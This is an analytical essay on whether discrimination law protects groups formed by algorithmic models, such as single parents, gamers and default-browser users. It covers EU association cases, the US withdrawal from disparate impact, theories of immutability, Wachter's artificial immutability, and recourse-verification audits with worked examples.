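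The court may since have softened its position. In December 2025 it considered a Danish law that cuts the number of public family homes in areas selected partly by their share of "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". According to Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark*, the court ruled that the law may discriminate by ethnic origin, depending on the circumstances, and left the assessment to the Danish court. Like "born outside Europe", "non-Western" does not describe a single ethnicity. But the Danish law explicitly classifies people by descent, unlike a model that uses forty behavioural features.

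Xenidis (2021), in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, proposes a structural reading of the protected grounds, in which ethnic origin is less a fact about a person than a name for one of the ways society produces disadvantage. A judge would then ask whether a penalty on foreign birthplaces reproduces the disadvantages of ethnic minorities, and would not need to match the birthplace to an ethnicity. This would bring more proxies within the law, but it would do little for users of a default browser unless the penalty on them also reproduced a disadvantage of this kind.

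### Protection through other people

A person can also have a claim because of someone else's characteristic. In *Coleman* (2008), a legal secretary said her employer had treated her worse than other parents because her son was disabled. The Court of Justice held that the ban on direct disability discrimination covered her, although she was not disabled.

*CHEZ* (2015) extended the idea to a whole neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, but at a readable height elsewhere. A shopkeeper there complained that she could not check her bill. She was not Roma, but the court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

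The newest case is *Bervidi*, an invented name for an Italian dispute. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Discrimination at work* (2025), describes a station operator who asked for fixed working hours so that she could care for her severely disabled son, but whose employer made only temporary arrangements. The court held that the ban on indirect discrimination based on disability protects parents in her position, and that employers must make reasonable adjustments for them unless the burden would be disproportionate. Concellón Fernández (2026), in *The Prohibition of Discrimination by Association Against Careers of Persons with Disabilities*, places the ruling in the line of cases that runs from *CHEZ*.

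These cases matter for clusters because a model can disadvantage every member of a cluster, including those without the protected characteristic. If a hiring tool marks down everyone who can work only fixed hours, a mother who needs those hours to care for her disabled child could now invoke disability, without having to show that the tool disproportionately affects women. If most people in the nameless cluster turned out to move the mouse as they did because of a tremor, *CHEZ* suggests that members without a tremor might also be able to complain. It is less certain that single fathers could use the same reasoning to claim indirect discrimination against women, since *CHEZ* was about ethnicity and *Bervidi* about disability.

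### The federal withdrawal from disparate impact

In the United States, covering an unlisted cluster through sex depends on disparate-impact liability, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate this liability as far as possible. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) dropped its pending disparate-impact cases about a month later. The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact at the end of September 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The agency's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), adopted on 4 June, rules out further disparate-impact litigation, while acknowledging that Congress wrote disparate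 impact into Title VII in 1991.

Five days later the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. Under the opinion, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" to a valid business purpose. Almost any model that predicts something useful about applicants could meet that standard. The claimant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity, both of which would be hard for a single mother challenging a proprietary model.

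The four-fifths rule comes from these guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda scheduled a final rule for November 2026 that would rescind part of them, effective January 2027. New York City's audits do not depend on the guidelines, because the city's own rule defines the impact ratio.

In lending, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact, since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from 21 July 2026, reasoning that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never authorised it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree. Lenders still may not openly charge someone more for being unmarried. Removing the test will most affect car loans, credit cards and personal loans, since mortgages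 also fall under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains.

The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and no agency can undo that ruling. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed rescinding its rules for assessing such claims (HUD, 2026). Lehman (2026) writes in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then have to work out the test on their own. The Justice and Transportation Departments have also removed disparate impact from their rules for organisations that receive federal money.

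For single parents, the position in late 2026 is as follows.

| Decision | Listed ground that covers them directly | Claim of disparate impact on women |
|---|---|---|
| Job | None in federal law | Yes, but the EEOC will not bring it |
| Car loan or credit card | Marital status | Rejected by the regulator, open in court |
| Mortgage | Marital status and familial status | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
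| Renting a home | Familial status | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |

### State law

Employees can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, and Epstein Becker Green knew of no court that had taken up the opinion's narrower reading. But a private claimant has to suspect the tool first, then pay for a lawyer and an expert.

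Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised disparate impact in employment, and New York and New Jersey strengthened their rules in late 2025. Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026) reports that Illinois followed on 31 July 2026, with a law that takes effect in January 2027. New Jersey's rules also cover housing and lending, and Mondaq's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* notes that they apply to automated screening of job applications. Texas has followed the federal approach. Its AI law forbids building or using a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and the National Law Review notes that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent.

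In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general published joint guidance on the dispute. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* maintains that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and still enforceable, and that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. It recommends that companies and public bodies collect data as one way to check their own practices. However, the guidance creates no new rights and concerns people who share a protected characteristic.

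States can also list more grounds than Congress does, although this is now contested. According to National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026), fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued HUD in March, alleging that it unlawfully ties funding for state agencies to limits on enforcing protections that go beyond the federal Fair Housing Act. New York State's Human Rights Law lists both marital and familial status for employment. A single parent rejected by a hiring tool in New York City therefore belongs to a listed group, but the city's required audits do not calculate a selection rate for single parents.

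## Immutability and choice

Discrimination law rarely lists a ground that gamers or users of a default browser can rely on, so anyone who wants the law to cover them has to show that they resemble the groups it already covers. One possible argument is that nobody should suffer for something they can't help. Courts and scholars have developed at least three tests from this idea, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same people.

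### Three versions of the criterion

Under the strict version, a trait counts as immutable if nobody can change it. US courts have usually had in mind traits that people are also born with, which is how *Frontiero* described sex. But people can acquire a trait that they cannot then change. *Against Immutability* (Clarke 2015) gives the example of a criminal record, which people may bring on themselves but cannot undo.

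The cost version adds traits that people could change, but only by giving up too much. Its best-known statement comes from Canada, where the constitution lists some grounds of discrimination and judges may add "analogous" ones. In *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999), members of a First Nation challenged a federal rule that let only those living on the reserve vote for the First Nation's council. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Corbiere v. Canada (1999)* (2009) explains that they argued "aboriginality-residence" was an analogous ground. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed. The judges thought that members living elsewhere could return to the reserve only at great cost, if at all. In a passage that the legal research company Alexi quotes, they defined an analogous ground as a trait that is "immutable or changeable only at unacceptable cost to personal identity".

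US asylum law has a similar test. People can get asylum if they face persecution for belonging to a "particular social group". In *Matter of Acosta* (1985), the Board of Immigration Appeals defined this as a group whose members share a trait that they cannot change, or one "so fundamental to individual identity or conscience" that they should not have to change it. Acosta had driven a taxi in El Salvador, where guerrillas threatened drivers who ignored their calls to strike. He lost, partly because drivers could escape the threats by changing jobs. Losing a livelihood is a serious hardship, but the board did not consider a job fundamental to identity or conscience.

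Under the choice version, a trait is immutable if no one may demand that a person change it, however easy the change would be. Religion is the standard example. Judge William Norris defended this version in *Watkins v. U.S. Army* (1989), after the army had refused to let a gay soldier re-enlist. Norris argued, as Clarke recounts, that racial discrimination would not become constitutional if medicine found a cheap and painless way to change skin colour. This example is a problem for the cost version, because for some people the change would no longer have a cost.

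Judges often don't separate how hard a trait is to change from whether a person chose it. *Corbiere* also refers to traits that the government has no legitimate interest in expecting people to change.

Canada may now be moving away from the *Corbiere* test. In *Kanyinda* (2026), a woman seeking refugee status challenged a Quebec regulation that excluded people in her position from subsidised daycare. The first judge refused to recognise immigration status as a new ground because it lacked the usual kind of immutability, according to York University's *Beyond Neutrality* (2026). The Supreme Court of Canada's majority decided the case on the ground of sex, but Chief Justice Richard Wagner preferred to rely on refugee-claimant status. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Bright Future for Canadian Equality Law?* notes that he weighed vulnerability, stereotyping, past disadvantage and several other factors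 instead of asking about immutability, as the court previously would have. Justice Suzanne Côté thought this status could not be an analogous ground, as Canadian Lawyer's *Refugee claimants in Quebec eligible for subsidized daycare* reports. People stop being refugee claimants once the authorities decide their case, so a test of permanence suits them badly, as it does most clusters, where membership is also temporary.

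### Whether people should answer only for what they control

The strict version rests on an argument about responsibility, and the cost version borrows much of it.

1. People should bear a disadvantage only for what they control.
2. Some of their traits are outside their control.
3. Those traits should therefore not put them at a disadvantage.

The argument is most persuasive when it concerns children. In *Weber v. Aetna* (1972), a compensation scheme had denied a dead worker's benefits to his children because they were born outside marriage. The US Supreme Court objected that no child is responsible for his birth.

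But the first premise is too strong as a general rule. Sangiuliano, in *Discrimination*, finds it counterintuitive to call universities discriminatory for selecting by intelligence. Foran (2022), in *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination*, makes the same point about a fire service that requires strength. Children cannot change their age either, but Wachter observes that nobody objects to a minimum working age, since it protects them.

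The premise could be limited to traits that are irrelevant to the decision. The legal scholar John Hart Ely replied that this would leave little of the immutability theory, and Clarke agrees. If an employer may consider intelligence but not race because only intelligence is relevant, it makes no difference that both are unchosen.

The second premise is true, but it is hard to say which traits it covers. Talent and even the motivation to work hard may be a matter of luck, but the law protects people with disabilities even when the disability resulted from drinking or a car accident. Clarke cites psychological research showing that people who already disapprove of someone tend to exaggerate how much control that person had. A judge who thinks gaming is a waste of time may therefore be too quick to conclude that gamers could stop.

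Even if both premises held, they would show only that the law should protect unchosen traits, not that it may ignore chosen ones. In fact, the law protects religion and pregnancy. Courts have nonetheless refused to protect some traits because people can change them. Clarke describes rulings that let employers ban long hair for men but not for women, on the ground that people can cut their hair. She borrows the legal scholar Kenji Yoshino's reply that Jews can generally convert or hide their religion, while Black people generally cannot change or hide their race, but this does not make antisemitic laws any more legitimate than racist ones.

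### Clarke's objections to the newer versions

The cost and choice versions of immutability cover religion and pregnancy, and they helped gay couples win marriage cases in several US courts. Clarke accepts that they were useful in those cases but opposes using them as a general test of which traits discrimination law should protect, especially at work.

Her main objection is that these tests conceal a moral judgment. Norris himself wrote that nobody could seriously argue that burglars form a suspect class. But the importance of a trait to someone's identity cannot explain why burglars are different, because burglary might be central to a burglar's identity. Judges must first decide that being gay is acceptable and burglary is not, and the talk of identity then hides that decision from scrutiny. Foran argues more bluntly that if a trait people "should not have to change" just means a trait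 the law ought to protect, the test assumes what it was supposed to establish.

Asking people which attachments are fundamental to them would not solve this problem because, as Foran points out, some care more about their football team or star sign than about their race or sex. A law that relied on their answers would have to protect football fans, and it might not protect someone who attaches no importance to being Black. If judges decided instead, Clarke's objection would apply again.

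The newer versions also leave out people who take no pride in the trait that counts against them. Clarke writes that most people would change their weight if they could, and that many would deny it is central to who they are. For people with criminal records, arguing from identity could backfire, because an employer who refuses to hire them already believes that crime is part of their character. She would rather focus on the employer's conduct. A test of immutability examines the applicant's life in general, but the dispute is about whether the employer has a good reason to exclude people like them from a particular job, and about how such exclusions accumulate across society.

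Patrick Shin, another legal scholar, offers counterexamples to both the strict and choice versions. In Wachter's account, star signs, singing ability and mathematical skill are all immutable, and some people regard them as important parts of their personality, but Shin does not think an employer who selected by these traits would be discriminating in the legal sense.

Tarunabh Khaitan's general theory of discrimination law adds a condition about group disadvantage. In Wachter's summary, the trait must be either morally irrelevant or a valuable choice, and it must also mark out a group that is substantially and persistently worse off than others. The added condition excludes star signs, since people born under one sign are not worse off than people born under another. It excludes intelligence less easily. Sangiuliano objects to theories based on group disadvantage because low intelligence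 is associated with poverty, yet few people would call selective university admissions discriminatory. Khaitan can answer that intelligence is morally relevant to success, but that answer again relies on relevance to decide a case that immutability could not.

Immutability is still worth keeping as a criterion, though in a smaller role. Foran rejects it as a condition for protection, but he concedes that a test can harmlessly cover too many traits if other tests narrow them down. Shin's examples therefore refute only someone who relies on immutability alone. Being unable to leave a group also makes a penalty worse. If a hiring tool marks an applicant down for a fixed trait, the applicant will face the same penalty at every employer that uses the tool, and nobody can defend the penalty as an incentive to behave differently.

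Clarke considers the view that penalizing people for an irrelevant trait is more suspect when they cannot change it. She objects that this view also makes penalties on changeable traits less suspect, which helps those in power demand conformity. This is a serious objection to using changeability to decide what an employer may do. It is much weaker against using the burden of changing only to help measure how badly a penalty hurts, because that use does not imply that people who could leave a group should do so.

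### Single parents, gamers and browser users

Single parents do not meet the strict version of the immutability test. Some are widowed or abandoned, but judges generally hold parents responsible for becoming parents, and a single parent can marry. Single parents easily meet the looser version, which covers traits that people could change only through an unacceptable sacrifice. A single mother would have to find a partner or give up her child to leave the group, and no one should be expected to do either to get a loan. The Ontario Bar Association's *Intersectionality in Section 15 Discrimination Claims* supports this conclusion, since it lists marital status among the grounds that Canadian courts have already added.

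Single parents probably also pass the version of the immutability test based on choice, because having children and deciding whom to marry are among the most fundamental choices people make. But calling single parenthood a choice is an awkward way to describe a woman whose husband has left her, since she never chose to be single and may hate it. The argument works better if it rests on her decision to keep raising her child.

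As a group, gamers fail all three versions. They fail the strict version because they can stop playing. Most also fail the cost version, because they would lose only a hobby and perhaps some friends, but a few, such as professional players or housebound people whose whole social life is online, would lose much more. The result under the choice version depends on who judges. Some gamers would sincerely call gaming central to their identity, as some football fans would say of their team, but a court would almost certainly disagree.

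Users of a default browser fail all three, because switching is easy and hardly anyone's identity depends on their browser. The exceptions are people who cannot switch for practical reasons, such as those who apply for jobs from a library computer that does not let them install software.

These verdicts fit Wachter's general conclusion that groups formed by algorithms tend to satisfy neither version, because they are neither fixed like race nor fundamental like religion. She cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who gives the example of sleeping habits, which a model might use to predict job performance or loan repayment. Sleeping habits are not fixed, and they fall outside discrimination law because they are not central to anyone's self-determination.

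But sleeping habits can be very hard to change. A nurse on permanent night shifts sleeps during the day, and she could stop only by changing her hours or her job. Under *Corbiere*'s wording she probably has no claim, because she would lose income rather than her identity. *Acosta* treated a taxi driver's job similarly. Canadian wording was more generous earlier, in *Egan v. Canada* (1995), which accepted sexual orientation as an analogous ground. One judge there spoke of traits "changeable only at unacceptable personal costs", as Alexi quotes him, and read literally, that phrase could include the nurse's lost wages.

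### Ordering clusters by the cost of leaving them

Auditors can rank the clusters that do badly under a model by how hard it would be for a member to leave, without deciding which traits are fundamental. For each cluster, the auditor looks for the least burdensome change that would stop the model from placing a person in it, then estimates the burden on the person's money, time, relationships and conscience. The broader wording from *Egan* is the better guide here, because losing a job harms people whether or not it was part of their identity.

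How easily someone can leave a cluster depends on how the model defines it as well as on the people in it. If a lender's model counts the hours someone played this month, a gamer can leave by playing less. If it counts five years of game purchases, gaming becomes more like a criminal record, because someone who gave it up long ago may still have to wait for the old purchases to drop out of the data.

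| Cluster | Cheapest way out | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Single parents | Find a partner or give up custody | Very high |
| Night workers who sleep by day | Change hours or jobs | High for most |
| Gamers, identified by five years of purchases | Stop buying games and wait | Up to five more years of the penalty |
| Gamers, identified by current play | Play less | Low for most, high for a few |
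| Users of a default browser | Install another browser | A few minutes for most |

These are rough judgments, and two auditors might disagree about the middle rows. The difficulty of leaving a cluster also varies among its members, so an auditor should record it both for a typical member and for those who would find it hardest to leave. An average of a few minutes would hide the greater difficulty for an applicant using a library computer.

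Ranking groups by how hard they are to leave shows how hard a penalty would be to escape, but not whether it is unfair. People who cannot lift heavy weights might rank above night workers, yet a fire service could still have good reason to reject them. A low rank does not excuse a penalty either. An employer who rejects people for the browser they use still owes them a reason, even if they could have switched.

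The order also depends on people knowing what to change. The unnamed cluster cannot be placed in the table because nobody can say which combination of scrolling and clicking would move a person out of it.

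## Immutability created by opaque models

People in an unnamed cluster could change how they scroll and click, and they remain in it only because they don't know that it exists or which movements put them there. Wachter proposes that the law treat this as artificial immutability. A characteristic is artificially immutable if people cannot control it in practice because of how a model builds and uses it. It need not be inborn, central to anyone's identity or a hardship to change, so the theory can cover clusters that fail every test of ordinary immutability.

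Before proposing the theory, Wachter accepts that clusters rarely meet the criteria for protected grounds, that a model does not consider anyone inferior, and that often no recognisable group does better than the cluster. She therefore bases her argument on the harm. If a lender refuses someone a loan because of the way she scrolls, she has to manage without it, just as she would if the lender had refused her because of her race.

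### Control over access to basic goods

Scholars disagree about whether discrimination law serves liberty, equality or dignity. Wachter thinks most of them would still agree that it should secure access to goods such as education, work, health care, loans and housing, so that people can pursue their own goals. People need to be able to plan to pursue those goals. A pupil who knows that universities select by grades can study to improve their grades. Employers and lenders want discretion, and Wachter regards the criteria they use as a compromise between that discretion and people's need to plan. She proposes four marks of a good criterion.

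- Stability: the criterion stays the same for long enough that people can plan around it.
- Transparency: people can find out what the criterion is.
- Empirical coherence: the criterion has a proven, or at least an intuitive, connection with the decision.
- Normative acceptability: the criterion complies with the law and with social norms.

The last of these cannot help to decide what discrimination law should cover, because complying with discrimination law is part of it.

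Grades have an intuitive link to later study, although Wachter acknowledges that they carry racial and gender bias. Her examples of bad criteria include how fast a borrower scrolls, whether they use capital letters in a form, and whether their Facebook friends have defaulted on loans. She also writes that job applicants do better if they apply through Chrome than through a default browser. Her source for the browser claim is a 2013 article in *The Atlantic*, cited through a law journal, and the lending examples come from a press report of the same year. These sources show that companies were interested in such data, but they are weak evidence of what lenders and employers do now.

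### Five sources of artificial immutability

Wachter lists five ways in which models deprive people of control.

- Opacity is a lack of information about the model's purpose, data or thresholds. An applicant who doesn't know that a lender considers her browser has no reason to change it. Opacity comes in degrees, and so does the immutability it creates.
- Vagueness means that people get information too imprecise to act on. A bank might disclose that online behaviour counts, but not which behaviour it likes.
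- Instability means that the model changes over time or makes unpredictable errors. Someone might give up gaming to satisfy last year's model and find that this year's model penalises something else.
- Involuntariness and invisibility concern reactions that people can't control or don't notice. Software that analyses job interviews can track eye movements, sweating and heartbeat.
- Lack of a social concept means that people have no word or shared idea for the characteristic. Signals from a phone's accelerometer, the sensor that registers movement, can define a group that means nothing to anyone.

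Wachter argues that transparency, which many proposals for regulating AI rely on, is not enough. Applicants who learn that software is tracking their eyes still cannot control how their eyes move, and they do not know what the ideal movement would be. Disclosure also works best for simple, stable criteria, whereas companies use machine learning because it can find complicated patterns and update them.

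This is convincing for eye movements and for models that keep changing, but much less so for opacity and vagueness, which consist of missing information. If a lender penalises default browsers and announces it, most applicants can install another browser before they apply. They might still complain that browsers have nothing to do with repaying loans, but they could no longer say they have no control. Lenders have a reason to keep such a rule secret, because an applicant's browser no longer predicts anything once everyone has switched.

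Wachter leaves open whether using an artificially immutable characteristic is wrong. She would first establish whether membership of a group is immutable (like having blue eyes), immutable in practice (like web traffic) or chosen (like owning a dog). She would then ask whether the use is justified, which depends on the context. An airline may reject pilots for poor eyesight, even though they can't help it, while an employer may have no right to ask people to give up a dog. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *AI, Anti-Discrimination Law, and Your (Artificial) Immutability*, a summary of a podcast interview with Wachter, reports the same position, that organisations may use immutable traits if they can explain why the traits are relevant. Her separate test for this is a "right to reasonable inferences".

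The objection that immutability cannot distinguish race from intelligence does not defeat her argument, because she separates the two questions and does not expect immutability to make that distinction. But she also writes that criteria should rest "solely on characteristics within a person's control", which would rule out eyesight tests unless the law made an exception. It is easier to defend the weaker principle that a company owes people a good reason if it judges them by something they can't control.

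### Whether the theory identifies a group

A lender that keeps its model secret hides it from all applicants, including those it accepts. If secrecy alone makes a characteristic immutable, then every applicant has an immutable characteristic, and an auditor has no more reason to examine outcomes for gamers than for dog owners. The theory might even extend to human interviewers who look for people who will "fit in" but cannot explain what they mean by it.

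Wachter can reply that she is only trying to establish a lack of control, and that the later justification test will separate harmful uses from harmless ones. This reply makes the theory's breadth less alarming, but it also means the theory is more useful for identifying models that need a justification than for choosing which clusters to audit.

It is also debatable whether losing control is a form of discrimination. If an inscrutable model gives every applicant the same chance of a loan, all of them have lost control, but none is worse off than the others. Wachter herself notes that many scholars see no discrimination in random decisions by private companies, and that such decisions might even count as fairer because protected groups play no part in them.

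She argues that comparing groups works poorly for AI because there may be no fixed or coherent group that the model treats better. She also cites the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau, who asks whether each person has the freedom "to which he is entitled", regardless of how much others have. On that view, a lender could wrong all its applicants even if it treated them equally.

Published responses to this part of the theory are scarce. Joshua Brand and Mélanie Gornet, researchers at the engineering school Télécom Paris, commented on a talk that Wachter gave there in November 2022. Brand places her closer to a liberal tradition that protects individual rights than to an egalitarian one that compares people's outcomes. He connects this with a duty to give valid reasons, and points out that a lender could accurately tell someone that it refused them because of their web browser and still not have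 given a valid reason. Gornet observes that a system can satisfy equality between groups by treating everyone badly. She wonders whether the individual approach could be expressed mathematically, as equality between groups can, and suspects that it will always need human judgment as well.

Brand's reading seems right, but it is awkward for Wachter. If the wrong is denying people reasons and control, companies owe both to everyone, and the duty may fit better in data protection law than in discrimination law. For the complaint to fall under discrimination law, someone would have to show that a model takes more control away from some groups than from others.

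### Clusters that do not last

Wachter calls clusters "ephemeral" and says some may exist only briefly. Counting this as a source of immutability is odd, since immutable traits normally last. A lender with an unstable model might refuse someone in January and accept her in June, although she has done nothing in between. She could not have planned for this, but the refusal was not permanent either. The people grouped with her in January may have nothing in common with her by June.

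The emphasis on planning explains how instability harms an individual, but not why the people a model happens to refuse in January form a group. An auditor could test whether they do by running the same applicants through successive versions of the model. Suppose the January and June versions each refuse 100 of 1,000 applicants. If 90 people are refused both times, mostly the same people are losing even though the clusters have changed, and the auditor can look for what they share. If only about ten are refused both times, the overlap is no larger than chance would produce, and there is no lasting group to protect.

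### Checking whether refused people have a way out

Recourse is a feasible change that a person could make to turn a model's refusal into an acceptance. Auditors can use it to measure part of the control that Wachter has in mind. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes recourse verification, a procedure that tests whether a refused person has any recourse.

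1. The auditor lists the changes the person could make. Some features cannot change and others can change in only one direction, as when someone gains a doctorate. Changes can also depend on each other. Nobody can add two years to the history of a bank account without getting two years older.
2. The auditor applies every permitted combination of changes to the person's current data. The results are the reachable inputs.
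3. The auditor runs the model on each of them. If the model accepts any, the person has recourse. If it refuses them all, the person has none. If the auditor has checked only some of them and found no acceptance, the result is inconclusive.

In symbols, *x* is the person's current data, *a* is a change from the list of feasible changes *A*(*x*), and *f* is the model, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal:

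reachable inputs *R*(*x*) = { *x* + *a* : *a* in *A*(*x*) }

no recourse if *f*(*x*′) = 0 for every *x*′ in *R*(*x*)

The auditor needs to be able to query the model but does not have to see its code.

Kothari and colleagues illustrate this with an invented lender whose model uses only whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. The most accurate model rejects only people aged 60 or older who have applied before, a group that no statute lists. These 42 people cannot become younger or undo their earlier application, so none has recourse, although 15 of them would repay.

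The team also trained three types of model on each of three public credit datasets. On data about home equity loans, between 22% and 31% of the refused applicants had no recourse, depending on the model. One model with 22% was about as accurate as the model with 31%, so a lender could have left fewer applicants without recourse by choosing it. Models that performed equally well also differed in which applicants they left without recourse. In such cases it is hard to blame the outcome on the applicants, because another reasonable model would have given them recourse.

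Being trapped in rejection can perpetuate itself. Lenders learn who repays only from the people they lend to, so someone who can never get a loan can never show that she would have repaid one.

The results depend heavily on how carefully the auditor lists the possible changes. One of the models left 22% of refused applicants without recourse, but a simpler tool that ignored most of the links between features made it seem that about 99% had recourse. Another popular tool, applied to a different model, recommended impossible changes to 42% of refused applicants.

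### Two clusters with the same impact ratio

In an invented example, a lender gives applicants two points for having no credit card debt and one point for a higher income. It deducts one point for using a default browser and one for having bought a video game in the past five years. Applicants need two points to get a loan.

The auditor compares 200 default-browser users who buy no games with 200 gamers who do not use a default browser. The two clusters have identical finances. In each, 100 people with higher incomes and no card debt get the loan, and the other 100 do not. The auditor assumes that within six months people can clear a card debt or change browsers, but cannot raise their income or erase old purchases.

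| Refused applicants | Number in each cluster | Route for browser users | Route for gamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card debt, lower income | 40 | Change browser | None |
| Card debt, higher income | 35 | Clear the debt | Clear the debt |
| Card debt, lower income | 25 | Clear the debt and change browser | None |
| Share with no route | | 0% | 65% |

The browser-user and gamer clusters both have a selection rate of 50%. Applicants with the same finances but neither penalty would have a rate of 70%, so the impact ratio is 0.71 for both clusters. In an audit of outcomes, the two penalties would look equally serious, but only the gamers include people who cannot escape the penalty.

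Most people would guess that clearing a debt might help, but 65 of the refused browser users need to change their browser, either instead or as well, and are unlikely to think of that. Without an explanation from the lender, they are as stuck as the 65 gamers. A full explanation would give all the browser users a usable route but would not help the gamers. Wachter is therefore right that transparency can fail to restore control, but an auditor can calculate how many people it would help.

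The 65% figure assumes that people can't raise their income. If they can, every gamer has a way to get approved and the figure falls to zero. Kothari and colleagues advise auditors to exclude only changes that are indisputably impossible. A pay rise is not, so by that standard the lender would trap nobody. They add that such an audit can show that a model is harmful but not that it is safe, because real people face more obstacles than anyone can list in advance. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) recommends repeating the test under several plausible sets of assumptions. An auditor could report both figures for gamers and explain that the difference depends on whether they can raise their income.

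### Whole groups without recourse

Checking every reachable input is impossible when a feature such as income can take any value. Cheon and colleagues instead test a random sample of feasible changes. If the model refuses every one, the auditor can calculate how rare successful changes must be. For 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of feasible changes would work, the sample has to be larger than

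log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298

A person who passes this test as trapped might still have some unusual way out, but she would be unlikely to stumble on it.

Cheon and colleagues applied the method to a model they had trained on records of 29,400 defendants from New York State. They allowed each defendant's number of earlier arrests to fall to zero and their participation in programmes to increase. These changes could not alter the prediction for 17.3% of the defendants predicted to be arrested again. The main reasons were their age at release and a label marking them as drug abusers. Some laws list age as a protected ground, but hardly any list drug abuse under that name. A recourse audit can therefore reveal an unlisted group that the auditor had not thought to check.

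An auditor who tests only people in an existing dataset may miss others who will later receive a prediction they cannot change. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, therefore search all possible combinations of features for regions where nobody has recourse. They divided the home equity data into 155 groups by characteristics that people cannot change. Testing only the people in the training data wrongly cleared 37% of these groups, even though someone with a possible combination of features would have had no recourse.

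Their method needs access to the model but no personal data, so they could apply it to a risk score from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission. They found two groups, defined by age and sex, that the score could never rate as low-risk. Cheon and colleagues describe this result as a prediction that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his criminal history. Outside experts had audited the score periodically and missed this.

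Lawless and colleagues call fixed predictions a new kind of discrimination that is harder to identify than discrimination by race or sex, because it can arise from combinations of features. They found at least 100 regions without recourse in each of the three datasets they studied, including the home equity data. These are counts of possible trapped groups, not of people, and a region might be empty. The method works only for linear models, which add up weighted features. A lack of recourse is also not always a fault, since, as Kothari and colleagues point out, a filter for harmful content should not let people through for making superficial changes.

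These methods cannot measure recourse for the nameless cluster because they require features that people understand, such as income. Without such features, nobody can list the changes an applicant could feasibly make. An auditor could ask refused volunteers to apply several more times to see whether the model ever accepts them. This would show whether their results vary, but not what they should do differently.

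### The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European data protection law gives people some of the information they need to change how a model classifies them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as too risky. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That explanation is an example of what Wachter means by vagueness. The information CK received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

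The court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation is mainly meant to let her contest the decision, so it must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, it "could" be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

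Such an explanation might be enough for users of a default browser, who can switch browsers. A gamer might learn only that she would have got the loan without certain purchases, which she cannot undo. The judgment does not require that she be able to change the data, or that the lender give her another way to get the loan. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) suggests withholding the usual explanations from people whose predictions cannot change, and notifying developers or regulators instead. A European company probably could not refuse CK an explanation for that reason, but it could tell her plainly that nothing she can do would change the result.

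The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and each person has to assert it for herself. CK's explanation would not tell her how often the system rejects people like her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the explanation was true. Such a list would be a step towards an audit, but it may contain other people's personal data. If the company objects on that ground, it has to submit the list to a regulator or court first, and CK may never see it.

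## Relevance

CK has a right to learn how Dun & Bradstreet used her data, but the judgment does not require the company to use only data related to paying a phone bill. A gamer who learned that a lender had refused her a loan because of her game purchases would probably object that games have nothing to do with repaying a loan. The lender could reply that its records show a connection. Both could be right, because they mean different things by relevance.

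### Three meanings of relevance

- A trait is predictively relevant if people who have it differ, on average, in the outcome the company cares about, such as repaying a loan.
- It is causally relevant if it helps to bring that outcome about, so that changing the trait would make the outcome more or less likely.
- It is legitimately relevant if it is an acceptable reason for the decision.

The Dutch car insurers who charged more for house numbers with a letter could probably claim only predictive relevance. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the insurers had found a correlation between these house numbers and accidents in past data. If the correlation is reliable, an insurer has little reason to care whether living at number 4A causes anyone to crash. Drivers may still find the surcharge unfair because a house number has nothing to do with how well they drive, and they can object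 on that basis without mentioning any protected ground.

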